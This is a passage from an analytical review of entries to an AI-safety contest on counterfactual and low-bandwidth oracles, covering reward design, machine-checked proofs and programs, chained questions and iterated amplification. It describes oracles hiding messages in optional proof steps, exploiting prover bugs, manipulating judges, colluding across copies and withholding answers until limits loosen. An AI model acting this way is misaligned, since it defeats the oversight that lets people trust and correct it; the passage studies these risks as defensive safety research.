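A commenter pointed out that existing fault-localization software, which estimates where errors are likely to be, could reduce the expected length of the answer by giving the most suspicious locations shorter codes. If a program has a million lines and there are eight types of bug, specifying a line and a bug type takes about 23 bits. Suppose the software identifies 1,000 suspicious lines that contain the worst bug 80% of the time. An answer pointing to one of those lines takes about 14 bits, including one bit to show which code the oracle is using. An answer pointing elsewhere takes about 24 bits, so the average is about 16.

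This reduces the average length of an answer, but an oracle could still use one of the long codes, even for a line the software had rated unlikely to contain a bug. Allowing only the 1,000 suspicious lines would limit every answer to about 13 bits, but it would exclude the bugs that ordinary software can't locate, which are the ones people most need an oracle to find.

"Overlooked Comment" asks the oracle to pick the most underrated comment from all the existing comments on LessWrong. Judges receive the oracle's choice mixed with a few random comments, without knowing which is which, and say how much karma each deserves. The reward is the judges' average for the chosen comment minus its actual karma.

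Hiding the oracle's choice stops the judges from favouring a comment because an oracle recommended it. "Plan Criticism" has no such precaution, although someone outside the team could shuffle the two lines of thought before the work began. But because the reward is the judges' score minus the comment's existing score, a comment at −40 that the judges would put at 5 earns the oracle 45 points, while one at 2 that they would put at 35 earns only 33. The oracle will therefore choose ordinary comments that readers disliked over excellent ones that nobody read. Restricting the list to comments with few votes would make the reward better match what the title describes.

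### Ranking a million experiments

Another entrant wanted the oracle to rank a million experiments by how much practical knowledge people would gain from running each one in isolation.

1. The ranking goes to a program, which picks three experiments at random and tells people their names.
2. The program records which of the three the oracle ranked highest and lowest. It also keeps the names of the oracle's ten favourites overall, in random order, and deletes the rest.
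3. People run the three experiments, and independent experts rank them by the knowledge gained.
4. The program reveals what it kept. The oracle earns a reward only if its order for the three matches the experts' order.

A random ranking would match one time in six. The entrant compared this method with a simpler one, in which the oracle names ten experiments and people run one of them alongside one it did not name. People would then know which experiment the oracle had named. They might work harder on it or be more willing to consider its results important, and this would affect the oracle's choice.

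For example, suppose experts mark experiments out of ten, and a random experiment is equally likely to get any mark. Experiment A deserves 8, and the oracle's recommendation would add half a mark. Experiment B deserves 7, but its subject is fashionable, so a recommendation would add two marks. If the experts know the oracle's choice, A beats a random rival 85% of the time and B 90%, so the oracle recommends B. If they don't know, the chances are 80% and 70%, so it recommends A. The entry keeps the ranking hidden until the experts have finished, so a recommendation can't raise an experiment's mark.

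The method has another advantage if people can keep information from the oracle. They could run the three experiments before turning it on, then ask for the ranking. An oracle might doubt that people would run three random experiments once they had its answer, and if it was sure they wouldn't, it could gain no reward from an honest ranking. It might more easily believe that people had already run the experiments.

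However, the score rarely depends on the ten favourites, which are the part of the answer people will act on. The chance that any of them is among the three random experiments is about 3 in 100,000, so the oracle could put any ten experiments at the top and reduce its chance of a reward by at most 0.003 percentage points. As with rare erasures, the problem is in training, which would almost never correct a bad choice of favourites. The oracle also has far more choice in naming ten experiments (178 bits) than it has with the worldwide grid of places to search.

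The program could improve the test by drawing one of the three experiments from the ten favourites without revealing which. People would know that the oracle rated one of the three highly, but they would have to guess which one it was in order to treat it differently. Showing people one favourite instead of ten would reduce that part of the answer to about 20 bits.

### Apparent and actual insight

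Hiding the oracle's choice doesn't help if the experts are wrong about what is valuable. This problem is clearest in an entry that gives the oracle writing about how to make powerful AI safe, divided into short pieces such as paragraphs. The oracle picks the piece most worth further study. Researchers work on it for a fixed period, perhaps three months, then rate their progress against "some sensible baseline", and the oracle receives that rating as its reward.

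The method has an important advantage over "Plan Criticism", because nobody has to think of the problem in advance. The entrant's example is a paragraph with a dangerous hidden assumption in an otherwise promising approach. Every paragraph is on the list, so the oracle can select that one even if no reader has doubted it. But it can't identify what is wrong with the paragraph, and the researchers may spend three months studying it without finding the assumption.

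The entrant admitted that the reward encourages "apparent insight rather than actual insight". The reply in *Contest* was that this would remain a problem until people could measure actual insight. The reward can therefore favour a paragraph that leads to an elegant theory, even if the theory is false. Discovering that a favourite approach can't work may be more valuable, but researchers may find it harder to see as progress.

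A simple model shows how the length of the list affects this. Suppose each paragraph's rating is its real value plus the judges' error. The two are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, or standard deviation, and the oracle can predict both. It picks the paragraph with the highest rating, and on average half of the amount by which that rating exceeds the average is real value and half is error. With eight paragraphs, the chosen one is better than average by about one standard deviation, and the judges overrate it by the same amount. With 2,000 paragraphs, both figures rise to about 2.4 standard deviations.

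In this model, a longer list gives researchers a better paragraph but also makes them overestimate it more. The result is worse if a few paragraphs can impress them far beyond their merit, because a longer list is more likely to include one of these. In that case, a short list limits how badly the oracle can mislead researchers, but it also gives them fewer good paragraphs to choose from.

The problem is smaller in some of the other entries because their answers can be backed by harder evidence. An expert can make a program crash to prove that a bug exists, and police can show a court the explosives they found in a basement. People may still disagree about how serious the bug or the crime is, but the oracle can't earn much reward for reporting one that doesn't exist. Nobody can prove in the same way that a paragraph is interesting or a line of thought is useful, and people most need help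 with these questions.

One commenter, who was thinking out loud rather than entering the contest, noted that few questions are both valuable and easy to judge. They suggested asking the oracle a set of valuable questions together and rewarding it only for the answers that people could evaluate at the end of the episode. This would work best if the oracle couldn't tell beforehand which answers those would be, since it would otherwise have no reason to answer the other questions well. However, a capable oracle would often be able to tell.

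In James_Miller's entry, the oracle's score rises with the auction price of the rights to a material it helps invent. The oracle chooses up to seven items from a list of elements and compounds and gives a percentage for each. People use this recipe to try to make a new material that they can patent, then auction the rights. Bidders risk their own money, so they have more reason than a panel of judges to check whether the material is as good as it first seems.

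But buyers can have many reasons to pay. Donald Hobson later suggested that the oracle's best answer would be to "invent something obviously very dangerous", so that governments would bid against each other to keep it from their rivals. The list would offer little protection, because choosing seven substances from 10,000 takes about 81 bits, before adding the percentages, and people could check every substance on the list without learning what a mixture of seven would do.

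## Proofs, programs and other answers a machine can check

A computer can check a formal mathematical proof without anyone judging how insightful it is or bidding for the rights to it, so several entrants proposed asking a counterfactual oracle for answers that a machine could score.

After an erasure, the machine tests the hidden answer and scores the oracle at once, with no person involved. People can ask again immediately, whereas they had to wait a month with Armstrong's question about Google's share price. Erasures can also be frequent. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and erasures hide half of the answers. On average, people would lose one answer and ten minutes before getting an answer they could read. The oracle would earn a score in half of its episodes, which gives it far more to learn from than it would have if erasures hid one answer in a thousand.

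A proof also avoids the design's usual drawback, that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it, because a proof valid in that world is valid in every other. Erasure becomes almost unnecessary, since a machine can score every answer before anyone reads it. For an oracle that maximizes only its score in the current episode, scoring answers first gives the same protection as erasure, as long as nobody can change the score later.

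One commenter in *Contest* supposed that the counterfactual oracle could solve any optimisation or decision problem that a computer can evaluate, such as predicting how a protein folds. The entrant who wanted to recover bitcoin passwords looked for answers that nobody would read. A program would paste each password into the wallet, and the owner would pay a share of the money if the wallet opened.

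The machine that checks the answers still has to withstand whatever the oracle writes. A participant in the discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* asked how anyone could secure an automated system against a superintelligence, and was told that the contest was partly about this. Entrants mostly dealt with the problem by choosing a very simple checker.

### Theorems

Giammona proposed asking for a proof of an important theorem, perhaps one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The oracle would write the proof for a theorem prover such as Lean, software that checks each step against the rules of logic. After an erasure, the oracle's loss would be 0 if the prover accepted the proof and 1 if it didn't.

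The entry assumes that people have already put all current mathematical knowledge into such software, which they had barely begun to do in 2019. As a sign of Lean's potential, the entry cites a project that had added to Lean the definition of perfectoid spaces, which are objects in modern geometry, but not the theorems about them.

Giammona saw that people might not understand the proof and that the oracle might exploit a bug in the prover. To protect against bugs, Giammona suggested choosing at random among several provers. If one prover in five had a bug that let a false proof through, that proof would succeed 20% of the time. A real proof would still be the oracle's best answer, because it would always succeed. But if the oracle couldn't find one, a false proof would give it a 20% chance of success instead of none, and people would receive that proof whenever there was no erasure. Running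 all five provers before anyone reads the answer would catch the false proof. The oracle would then have to write five versions, because each prover has its own formal language.

Another entrant offered +1 for a correct proof, minus infinity for a false one and 0 for running out of time. The zero improves on Giammona's rule, under which an oracle that can't prove the theorem loses 1 whatever it writes, so it has no reason to prefer a blank page to any other text. But with an infinite penalty, even a tiny chance of a hardware fault makes silence the better choice, so this oracle would never answer. With a penalty of 99, it would answer whenever its proof had more than a 99% chance of passing.

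This entrant's examples were the P = NP problem and a proof that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, contradicts itself. Almost all mathematicians believe the axioms are consistent, in which case no such proof exists and the oracle would stay silent. It would also stay silent if a proof existed but was too hard to find, so its silence would be only weak evidence that the axioms are consistent.

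Giammona thought the main risk was faster progress in whatever the proofs made possible, since mathematicians were already trying to solve these problems. That could be a serious risk even if the oracle were entirely honest. For example, a proof that P = NP that included a practical algorithm would let whoever had it break most modern encryption.

Language models now solve mathematical problems and use Lean to check their proofs. Thomas (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, quotes Derek M. Jones's warning that a model may rewrite a problem to make it easier to prove, without showing that the new version is equivalent to the original. Lean then verifies only the new version, so independent verification also requires someone to compare it with the original. People who ask an oracle to prove a theorem would avoid this by writing the formal statement themselves, though they could still make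 a mistake in it.

### Programs

One entrant proposed using the oracle to compress data. People give it a string of characters, and it writes a program that prints the same string. The reward is large and negative if the program fails and inversely proportional to its length if it works. The entry also sets a time limit, which is necessary because no general method can tell whether a program will stop.

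A program much shorter than its output has captured a pattern in the data. The first million digits of pi take about 3.3 million bits to store, but a program that calculates them can fit into a few thousand. *The KoLMogorov Test*, a 2025 paper, points out that finding the shortest program for any given data is uncomputable. It set language models this task and found that they struggled to come close to the ideal. Nobody needs to know the shortest possible length to reward the oracle, since a shorter program always earns more.

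Giammona's comment also asked for a program to play a game against a chosen opponent in a simulation. The oracle would earn 1 if the program won more than half of its games and 0 otherwise. That threshold is too low, because a program exactly as good as its opponent would win more than 50 games out of 100 about 46% of the time, assuming no draws. Requiring at least 60 wins would reduce this to about 3%.

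In a more ambitious version, people ask the Oracle for one program that beats the best existing programs at a whole set of games. The entry allowed people to test the program on every game or on one picked at random. With ten games, a program that could win only nine would still have a 90% chance of passing the random test. The entrant hoped a successful program might reveal principles behind generally competent agents. But people would then have a capable agent they hadn't designed, and they couldn't infer from its score how it would behave outside the games.

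James_Miller's entry in *Contest* uses a finished experiment. Five years earlier, researchers gave various treatments to 100 mice with different cancers and recorded how long each mouse lived. The oracle writes a program that reads a plain-language description of a mouse, its cancer and its treatment, and estimates how long the mouse will live. After an erasure, an automated checker runs the program on all 100 mice. The score depends on how accurate and how short the program is.

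The preference for short programs stops the oracle from submitting itself as the program, which might lead people to run a copy of it without any of its restrictions. But this preference may also reward memorization. A lifespan of up to about 1,000 days takes ten bits to store, so a table of all 100 lifespans takes only 1,000 bits, far less than a program that can interpret English and model cancer. If the oracle has the results or can guess them, its best answer is a table with a simple way of recognizing each description. Testing the program on mice drawn from a group of 100,000 would make the table a thousand times as long.

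This problem is worse in James_Miller's companion entry, where the oracle writes a program that predicts the performance of machine learning software. The program would have one minute to estimate how well the software would do after a month of training. If it were accurate, developers could compare designs about 43,000 times faster than by training them. But the entry describes a test on only one piece of software. An oracle that could predict the result would write a short program that printed that number, which would be accurate on the test but useless for other software. A fair test would need many examples that the oracle couldn't identify beforehand.

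The comment with the proof and game entries ended with another idea, which was to have the oracle look for new phenomena in existing data, such as astronomical observations, so that nobody had to carry out an experiment it suggested. The writer could not turn this into an entry because a machine can confirm a pattern but can't easily check whether it is new or interesting, so the oracle might report something trivial. The writer also warned that a false theory could fit all the existing data and still lead people to do something dangerous.

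### How predictable history was

Gurkenglas's prize-winning idea about history is closely related to compression. It uses the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more.

Gurkenglas wanted to feed this predictor the records of human history in order and graph its score, which is the logarithm of the probability it had given to all the records so far. The score falls with every new record, and falls further when the record is more surprising. A record given a probability of one half lowers the score by one bit, and a record given a probability of one quarter lowers it by two.

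The line should become less steep as the predictor discards bad explanations. According to the entry, a line that straightened very quickly would suggest that the predictor had worked out the laws of the universe and was simulating it, while a line that kept curving for a long time would suggest that the predictor was gradually improving approximate models.

The entry also proposed looking for a flatter stretch during the Cold War. People can keep records of history only if they survive, so a predictor that had learned this would assign a probability near 1 to there being no nuclear war. But the effect would be very hard to see. If an ordinary forecaster gave nuclear war a 2% chance each year, 44 years without one would add only about 1.3 bits of surprise. The records of a single day contain vastly more than that.

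Armstrong didn't explain in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* why he couldn't make the idea precise, but some obstacles are clear from the entry. It was for a low-bandwidth oracle but gave no list of graphs to choose from. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so nobody can compute the correct graph to score an answer against. People would also have to decide which records to include and how to encode them. Far more records survive from recent decades than from earlier centuries, so the line could become steeper even if events were no harder to predict.

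The compression entry suggests a rough substitute. People could ask for the shortest program that prints a fixed set of records up to 1900, then up to 1901, and so on. The increase in length each year would indicate how much new information that year's records contained. A machine could check every program, but the graph would only be an estimate because the oracle might miss a shorter one.

### Messages in the optional steps

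One commenter suggested earning money from mathematical proofs, assuming that a correct proof in a formal language contains no hidden message. A reply in *Contest* rejected this assumption because unnecessary lemmas (intermediate results) and other extra steps could easily hide messages in a correct proof. Readers would find it hard to tell which steps the proof needed.

Even a proof without extra steps leaves its writer many choices. Ten lemmas that don't depend on one another can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, so their order can encode almost 22 bits. If a long proof offers 800 choices between two equally good steps, it can carry 100 characters of text. A program could remove some of this freedom by renaming every variable and sorting the lemmas, but it would have trouble detecting that a whole line of argument was unnecessary.

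A counterfactual oracle that cares only about its score gains nothing by using its choice among valid answers to send a message, but doing so wouldn't lower its score either, because the checker accepts every valid answer. The danger comes from an oracle with some further goal, and no one can tell from the score whether it has one. One commenter imagined an oracle hiding instructions in a published proof to help an accomplice get more computing power for later versions of the oracle.

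The compression entry offers more protection because extra text lowers the oracle's reward. Adding a 100-character message to a 10,000-bit program makes the program 8% longer and reduces the reward by about 7%. This would deter an oracle with only a weak interest in sending the message.

People could also run the checker and delete the proof. They would learn one bit of information, that the theorem was true, and nobody would read the optional steps. That would be enough for someone who only wanted to know whether a conjecture held, but it would disappoint mathematicians, who often value a proof more for its methods than for its conclusion.

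### Accepting only the shortest proof

A reply credits Gurkenglas with suggesting that the oracle give the shortest proof of a theorem. The oracle would also have to prove to an ordinary checking program that no shorter proof existed. People would read only the proof of the theorem, so a message hidden in the proof of shortness would never reach them.

Requiring the shortest proof removes unnecessary lemmas and detours, but several proofs may share the shortest length. If there are 1,024 of them, the oracle can still send ten bits of information through its choice. Another commenter suggested closing this gap by putting all possible proofs in a fixed order, like words in a dictionary, and requiring the first one. The oracle could then decide only whether to answer, which still conveys one bit per question. Over 800 questions, it could spell out 100 characters by answering some and refusing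 others.

Proving that a proof is the shortest may be much harder than proving the theorem. In principle, the oracle could show that every shorter text fails, but a 1,000-bit proof has about 2^1000 shorter texts. The oracle would need one argument that ruled them all out together, and for many theorems there may be no such argument of manageable length. The shortest proof is also likely to be hard to read, since the explanations and lemmas that help a person follow an argument add length.

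A simpler suggestion was to run several oracles and keep the shortest of their proofs. This doesn't guarantee that the proof is the shortest possible. If the real minimum is 10,000 lines and three oracles return proofs of 10,250, 10,300 and 10,400 lines, people will keep one that is 250 lines longer than necessary.

### Comparing several oracles

One entrant wanted to detect lies by asking several oracles the same mathematical question, because the entrant expected honest oracles to give the same answer and dishonest ones to lie in different ways. People would choose the number of oracles at random, train each from a different random starting point and tell them nothing about the outside world. A program would show people the result only if all the answers matched. Otherwise it would delete everything.

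Another oracle would check the proofs and answer only 0 or 1. A commenter pointed out that this didn't need an AI, since people could write a checker by encoding the rules of logic. A further oracle would be trained on examples to look for hidden messages. But collecting examples of a dangerous oracle's messages would require running a dangerous oracle. Someone in the thread suggested having an AI researcher hide messages in some proofs instead, though this would teach the detector to find only messages like the researcher's.

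The main difficulty is that dishonest oracles might also agree. One commenter asked why there shouldn't be a single most advantageous lie if there is a single best true answer. Oracles with the same hidden goal could each work out which message serves it best and produce the same text without communicating. The commenter thought it reasonable to expect liars to disagree more than honest oracles, but saw no way to prove that the difference would be large enough to measure.

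Honest oracles might fail the test. A theorem can have an enormous number of valid proofs, and two oracles with different training would probably find different ones, so the program would delete both. The comparison works only if the question has a single acceptable answer, such as the first proof in a fixed order, but that restriction already removes most of an oracle's room to hide a message in its answer.

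The entrant was also unsure about the scheme and compared it to using "nuclear weapons to make camp fire" because it required so many protections for a small practical benefit.

### Proving a limit on the oracle's influence

A further entry generalises the shortest-proof idea, which its writer calls "my" idea, so Gurkenglas evidently wrote it as well. People define the set of acceptable answers, even if they can't list them, and a default probability for each one. For example, they might give shorter texts more probability and treat texts of the same length equally. The oracle then writes a program that picks an answer at random, and proves to a simple checker that the program obeys the rule

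Q(x) ≤ c · P(x)

Here P(x) is the default probability of answer x among the acceptable answers, Q(x) is the probability that the oracle's program picks x, and c is a constant that people choose. If the checker accepts the proof, people run the program once and read the result.

When c = 1, the program must follow the default probabilities exactly, so the oracle can't favour any answer. Its only choice is whether to respond, which is one bit. Each doubling of c allows it one more bit of choice. The table shows the effect for 1,024 equally likely answers, one of which is dangerous.

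| c | Additional bits of choice | Fewest answers the program can pick from | Highest possible chance of the dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 512 | 0.2% |
| 32 | 5 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 100% |

The last row is an ordinary low-bandwidth oracle with a ten-bit list. For any set of dangerous answers, the risk is at most c times the risk under the default probabilities. The random numbers must come from a source that the oracle cannot predict or control. Otherwise, the oracle could write a program that meets the rule but still produces an answer the oracle has chosen.

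A small c is safer but makes the oracle's task much harder. To satisfy c = 1 for the proofs of a theorem, the oracle would have to understand the whole set of valid proofs well enough to sample from it fairly. A larger c lets the oracle ignore most of those proofs. Gurkenglas warned that starting with c = 1 and doubling it until the oracle answered would be disastrous if the oracle could cooperate with itself across episodes, because it could refuse to answer until c was large enough for it to do harm.

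The method also assumes that a random acceptable answer is usually safe, even when the oracle can rule out all but 1/c of the possibilities. Gurkenglas doubted this for programs that predict a sequence, because a random program might be dangerous even if it predicts as well as a safe one that humans might write. The same could apply to proofs, since proofs in many formal systems correspond to programs. A reader asked Gurkenglas to develop the model, but nobody in the thread assessed the longer version.

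Proving a limit on a program's output is at least a more modest task than proving the oracle's own good intentions, which another entry asked it to do. The proof concerns a program that people can define exactly, and it remains valid whatever the oracle's goals are.

*How to safely use an optimizer* proposes a related method that needs no such proof. People choose a random subset of all possible answers and accept only answers from it. A hash function, which turns any text into a seemingly random number, can determine which texts are in the subset. Suppose a million texts would solve a problem and 100 of them would harm their reader. If people accept one text in 10,000, about 100 solutions will remain, with only about a 1% chance that any of them is harmful. But solutions will be 10,000 times as rare, and so much harder for the oracle to find. The oracle can also still choose among the solutions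 that remain.

### Guessing a random text

Shakhova avoided giving the checker anything the oracle had written. People have a question whose answer is a text of *n* bits and a way to check whether a text is correct. After an erasure, they generate a random text of that length and check it. The oracle earns one point if the random text is correct and matches its prediction exactly, and nothing otherwise.

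The random text might happen to be one that persuades people to release the oracle, which could then give itself the full reward. Let p be the probability of this. The expected reward after an erasure is

- 1/2^n + p if the oracle predicts a correct answer
- p if it predicts a wrong answer
- p if it predicts a text that would get it released

The oracle gains nothing by predicting a text that would lead people to release it, because if that text came up at random, they would release the oracle whatever it had predicted. The correct answer is therefore its best choice, but by a margin of only 1/2^n.

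For *n* = 20, this advantage is one in 1,048,576, which leaves almost nothing to learn from in training, as with the funder's million teams. Even an Oracle that always predicted the correct answer would earn that point about once in a million erasures, or once in about 105 million episodes if 1% of episodes had an erasure.

People wouldn't need an oracle to find a 20-bit answer that a machine could check, because at 1,000 checks a second the machine could try every possible text in less than 18 minutes. The oracle would be useful for longer texts, but the reward for those is almost zero. A proof of 1,000 characters takes about 8,000 bits, and the chance of generating it at random is about one in 10^2408.

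Shakhova also pointed out that some texts may be wrong, and unable to get the oracle released, but still lead people to mark them as correct. The oracle will predict one of these if it doesn't know the real answer, or if people accept the misleading text more often. For instance, if they recognise a difficult correct answer 90% of the time but accept a persuasive wrong one 95% of the time, the wrong one has the higher expected reward. They would read it only after shutting the oracle down, but she warned that it might still be dangerous. A simple proof checker would reduce this risk because persuasive writing wouldn't affect it, though a wrong text that exploited a bug in the checker would still be marked as correct.

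## Chains of questions, and whether training would produce such an oracle

Most of the entries described so far involve only one question. William_S asked in *Contest* whether people could also enter procedures that ask a question, wait for it to resolve and then ask another, and Armstrong said yes. Such chains can build long answers out of short ones, or turn an oracle that only predicts into a system that acts. They also depend more heavily on the oracle optimizing for one episode at a time. Commenters on one of these entries argued at length about whether training could produce such an oracle.

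### Imitating a committee

Wei Dai's "Superintelligent Agents" proposes asking a counterfactual oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, then having a machine do it. The design is powerful because the committee may recommend asking the oracle another question.

1. The oracle predicts that the committee would ask what would happen if the charity carried out the first project. The machine puts this question to the oracle.
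2. The oracle predicts the result. If an erasure hides the prediction, the charity really carries out the project, and the committee describes the result or gives it a score.
3. The machine does the same for the other 19 projects.
4. The oracle predicts which project the committee would recommend if it knew all 20 predictions, and the machine starts that project.

Wei Dai wrote that this would in effect be a kind of quantilizer, a proposed AI design that picks at random from the best few per cent of actions drawn from a source people trust. Unlike a search through every possible action, the design limits how far the system can stray from ordinary behaviour. If one ordinary suggestion in a million would cause a disaster, choosing the best of 20 raises the risk to at most 20 in a million.

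The second step can be expensive. If erasures hide 1% of answers, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 predictions is hidden, and the charity then has to carry out a project it hasn't compared with the others. The list can therefore include only projects that people would be willing to carry out. Making erasures 100 times rarer would reduce the chance to 0.2%, but the oracle would have even fewer scores to learn from.

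Wei Dai connected the oracle directly to the machinery "to let the agent act faster", so nobody checks the last prediction before the machine acts on it. A real committee might notice that a recommendation was absurd, but in this design the machine acts on a wrong prediction as if it were a decision.

### Rehearsing a debate

In "Debate prep", a counterfactual oracle predicts the video or transcript of an upcoming debate. The candidate uses the prediction to prepare, then asks the oracle to predict the same debate again. They repeat this until they consistently win or an erasure occurs.

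If an answer is erased, the candidate goes into the real debate with the preparation they have done so far, without asking another oracle for a replacement. The oracle is scored against that debate, so each transcript describes how the debate would go if the candidate stopped using the oracle now. The candidate needs to know this to decide whether to go another round. With a 1% chance of erasure in each round, they would get through 30 rounds about 74% of the time.

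It is harder to tell when a candidate "consistently wins". If the oracle writes the most likely debate, a candidate with a 55% chance of winning may see a victory every time they ask. If it samples transcripts according to their probabilities, the same candidate would see five wins in a row only about 5% of the time, so repeated sampling would be a better test. If the opponent also has an oracle, each oracle would have to predict a debate that depends on the other's prediction, as in the earlier example of two oracles forecasting the same company's profit.

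In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong praised Wei Dai's "interesting iterated Oracle idea" without describing it, so it is unclear which entry he meant. "Debate prep" is more likely, because it is the only one of Dai's entries with an instruction to repeat a question until satisfied. But "Superintelligent Agents" also involves repeated questions, and it better fits Armstrong's remark that the idea suggested other avenues to explore.

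### Building a long answer from short ones

sandfort, who also proposed the delayed alert for traders, wanted to combine many low-bandwidth oracles. The scheme begins by turning each one into a counterfactual oracle with the method described earlier, in which people try a random item from the list after an erasure. sandfort's infinite penalty for a mismatch made every answer equally bad, but any finite penalty *c* works. If the list has *n* items and a low-bandwidth oracle would have earned R(o) for answering *o*, the expected reward after an erasure is

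R(o)/n − c(n − 1)/n

The second term is the same for every answer, so the oracle names the item with the highest R(o). Even a penalty of 1,000 wouldn't change its choice.

People almost never have to evaluate a converted oracle, so they can run many in a row. In sandfort's example, people ask each oracle in turn for advice on making a better computer processor. If an erasure occurs, they build a processor using the advice so far, and its performance determines the score. If 100 oracles each choose from 32 items, the complete answer has 500 bits, or about 62 characters. With one erasure in 1,000 questions, the chain has a 90% chance of reaching the end.

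sandfort claimed that the result would be much safer than an equally long answer from a single oracle. There is some reason to believe this. In the earlier example of a ten-bit message split between two oracles, the danger was that the first would write half of a message and profit when the second completed it. In sandfort's chain, each oracle's score comes from a world where the chain stops at its own step, so it gains nothing from what later oracles add.

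The same feature makes the advice short-sighted. Suppose a new chip layout and a new cooling system improve a processor together, but either one alone makes it worse. No oracle will recommend the layout first, because it is scored as if the cooling system will never follow. sandfort also conceded that converting an oracle doesn't make it any safer. After an erasure, people still act on an item from the list and judge the result, so an item that misleads the judges can earn a high score.

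A second entry in the same comment is meant to filter out unreliable answers. sandfort argued that an uncertain counterfactual oracle may favour self-confirming predictions even though nobody reads them after an erasure, because people may come to believe the same thing on their own. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rumour ruins a bank and its share price falls to exactly zero. Otherwise, the price could be any of a hundred values, each less than 1% likely. If the oracle is rewarded only for predicting the exact price, it will predict zero.

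The remedy is to have a second oracle, with the same erasure, predict the first one's score, and to discard the first one's answer if the expected score is too low. That would remove the prediction of zero, which has only a 10% chance of being right, but also honest forecasts of anything hard to predict. sandfort later corrected the general claim, which holds only to the extent that the oracle is mainly uncertain about things its prediction would affect, and that self-confirming predictions score better than the alternatives.

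### A small tree of questions

The oracle's essay on coffee could be no better than a human expert's. The prize-winning entry by evhub raises that limit by letting the human consult the oracle, as in Paul Christiano's method of iterated amplification.

In evhub's notation, M is the oracle and M(Q) is its answer to the question Q. H(Q|M) is the answer a person would give to Q if they could ask the oracle anything except Q itself. After an erasure, a person answers Q this way without seeing M(Q), and a program, *d*, measures the distance between the two answers. The loss is

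L = d(H(Q|M), M(Q))

Suppose a town wants to know how much it would save by building a flood wall, and people divide the question as follows:

- **Q:** How much would the wall save over 50 years?
  - **Q1:** How much damage would it prevent in an average year?
    - **Q1a:** How likely is a serious flood in any one year?
    - **Q1b:** How much damage would the wall prevent in such a flood?
  - **Q2:** How much would the wall cost?

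The oracle answers $0.4 million to Q1 and $12 million to Q2. A person multiplies the first figure by 50, subtracts the second and gets $8 million. If the oracle's own answer to Q was $7 million, its loss is $1 million.

If an erasure hides the answer to Q1, a person asks the oracle the two questions below it. The oracle answers 5% and $10 million, from which the person calculates an average of $0.5 million a year. The oracle's answer to Q1, $0.4 million, was too low, so training moves it towards $0.5 million. Once the oracle gives that figure, the next person to work on Q will get 50 × 0.5 − 12 = $13 million, so correcting an answer low in the tree changes the standard for the main question.

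The idea is attractive because a trained oracle could replace a great deal of human work. If every question leads to two more and the tree has ten levels below the main question, it contains 2,047 questions. At an hour each, answering them all would take a person about a year of full-time work. The oracle would learn to give roughly the same final answer in one step.

evhub said at the outset that the scheme "doesn't actually work" because nothing guarantees inner alignment, meaning that the trained system pursues the objective people trained it on. But evhub thought it had a good chance of outer alignment, meaning that the objective itself asks for the right thing.

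### Answers that make other answers predictable

Wei Dai tentatively asked whether the oracle might shape its answers to sub-questions to make the main question easier. In the flood example, it could answer Q1 with a persuasive claim that flood walls never pay for themselves and that the person should report a saving of zero. It would then answer zero to Q and have no loss on that question.

Another commenter in *Contest* described a more complete version, in which the oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument that the reader should repeat that argument as their own answer. Wherever a person consulted the oracle, their answer would match the oracle's perfectly, whatever the question.

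Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, replied that each answer is supposed to maximize the payoff on its own question, so an oracle answering Q1 gains nothing from a better score on Q. If the oracle also optimizes for its score on other questions, asking questions one after another is already a problem, because it could give a first answer that leads to an easier second question.

Wei Dai thought this was a reasonable objection, but still saw a difference between nested and successive questions. With nested questions, the oracle answering the main question benefits if the oracle below gives a convenient answer, so it might use what he called "simulation warfare". The idea seems to be that one system simulates another to influence it, since the second can't tell whether its question is real or part of a simulation where the first controls its reward. When questions come one after another,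 each oracle's question is already fixed when it starts, so it has no such reason to influence an earlier one.

Christiano doubted that the difference was so clear, because an oracle's behaviour on one question can affect both the next question and its correct answer. Wei Dai said he had assumed each question would include all the relevant history, so later oracles would already know what earlier ones had done. He then realised that an escaped oracle could supply a false history.

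### Erasing the whole tree

evhub considered rewarding the oracle only when erasures hide the answers to all the sub-questions too. People would then work without any of its answers, so it couldn't manipulate them. But in the flood example, five independent erasures with a probability of 1% each would coincide only once in 10 billion attempts.

To make more use of partial erasures, evhub suggested increasing the probability of erasure with each sub-question, or making the reward grow exponentially with the depth of the erasure. Most of the expected reward would still come from trees with complete erasure. With independent 1% erasures, the reward would have to grow more than a hundredfold for each additional erasure to outweigh its rarity.

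Wei Dai pointed out a more basic problem. After a complete erasure, people have to answer every question in the tree by hand, and the number of questions grows exponentially with the tree's depth. If each question leads to five others, a tree with ten levels below the main question contains about 12 million questions. Answering them at an hour each would take more than 6,000 years of full-time work. People would run out of resources before they finished, and the oracle would have no useful result to predict. He thought it would make more sense for the oracle to predict what people would write after thinking normally for a while, as with his forum posts. He didn't see what iterated amplification added. evhub accepted the point.

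The next proposal returned to the original loss and tried to remove any benefit from cooperation between answers. Let d(Q) be the distance between the oracle's answer and the person's. The new loss is

L(Q) = d(Q) − the average of *d* for the other erased questions in the tree

Suppose three erased questions have distances of 1, 2 and 6. Their losses are −3, −1.5 and 4.5, which add up to zero. If the oracle manipulated people and halved all three distances, the losses would still add up to zero, so the manipulation would not reduce the total loss. The formula needs at least two erased questions, because otherwise there is no average to subtract. With five questions and a 1% erasure rate, about 98% of the trees with any erasure have only one erased question.

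evhub then explained why the new loss might make no difference to training. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, repeatedly makes small changes to a model that reduce its loss. The subtracted average doesn't depend on the answer to Q, so it is a constant as far as that answer is concerned. If a small change to the model reduces the first distance from 1 to 0.9, the loss falls by 0.1 with or without the subtraction. Gradient descent would therefore make the same changes as before, and would be no more likely to produce an oracle that cares only about one question.

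Liam Donovan asked whether people could use a different oracle for each sub-question. evhub replied that this might not help if nobody knows what the oracles' goals are. It could be almost impossible to tell from an oracle's behaviour in training whether it values its copies' rewards as much as its own or values only its own.

### What training selects

Christiano called the whole discussion about what each oracle would want "a doomed game". He objected to the argument that because manipulation doesn't increase the reward, a model that wants reward won't manipulate people, and so the trained model won't either. He wanted an argument about selection instead, showing that a suitable model exists and that "training will find a model with property P."

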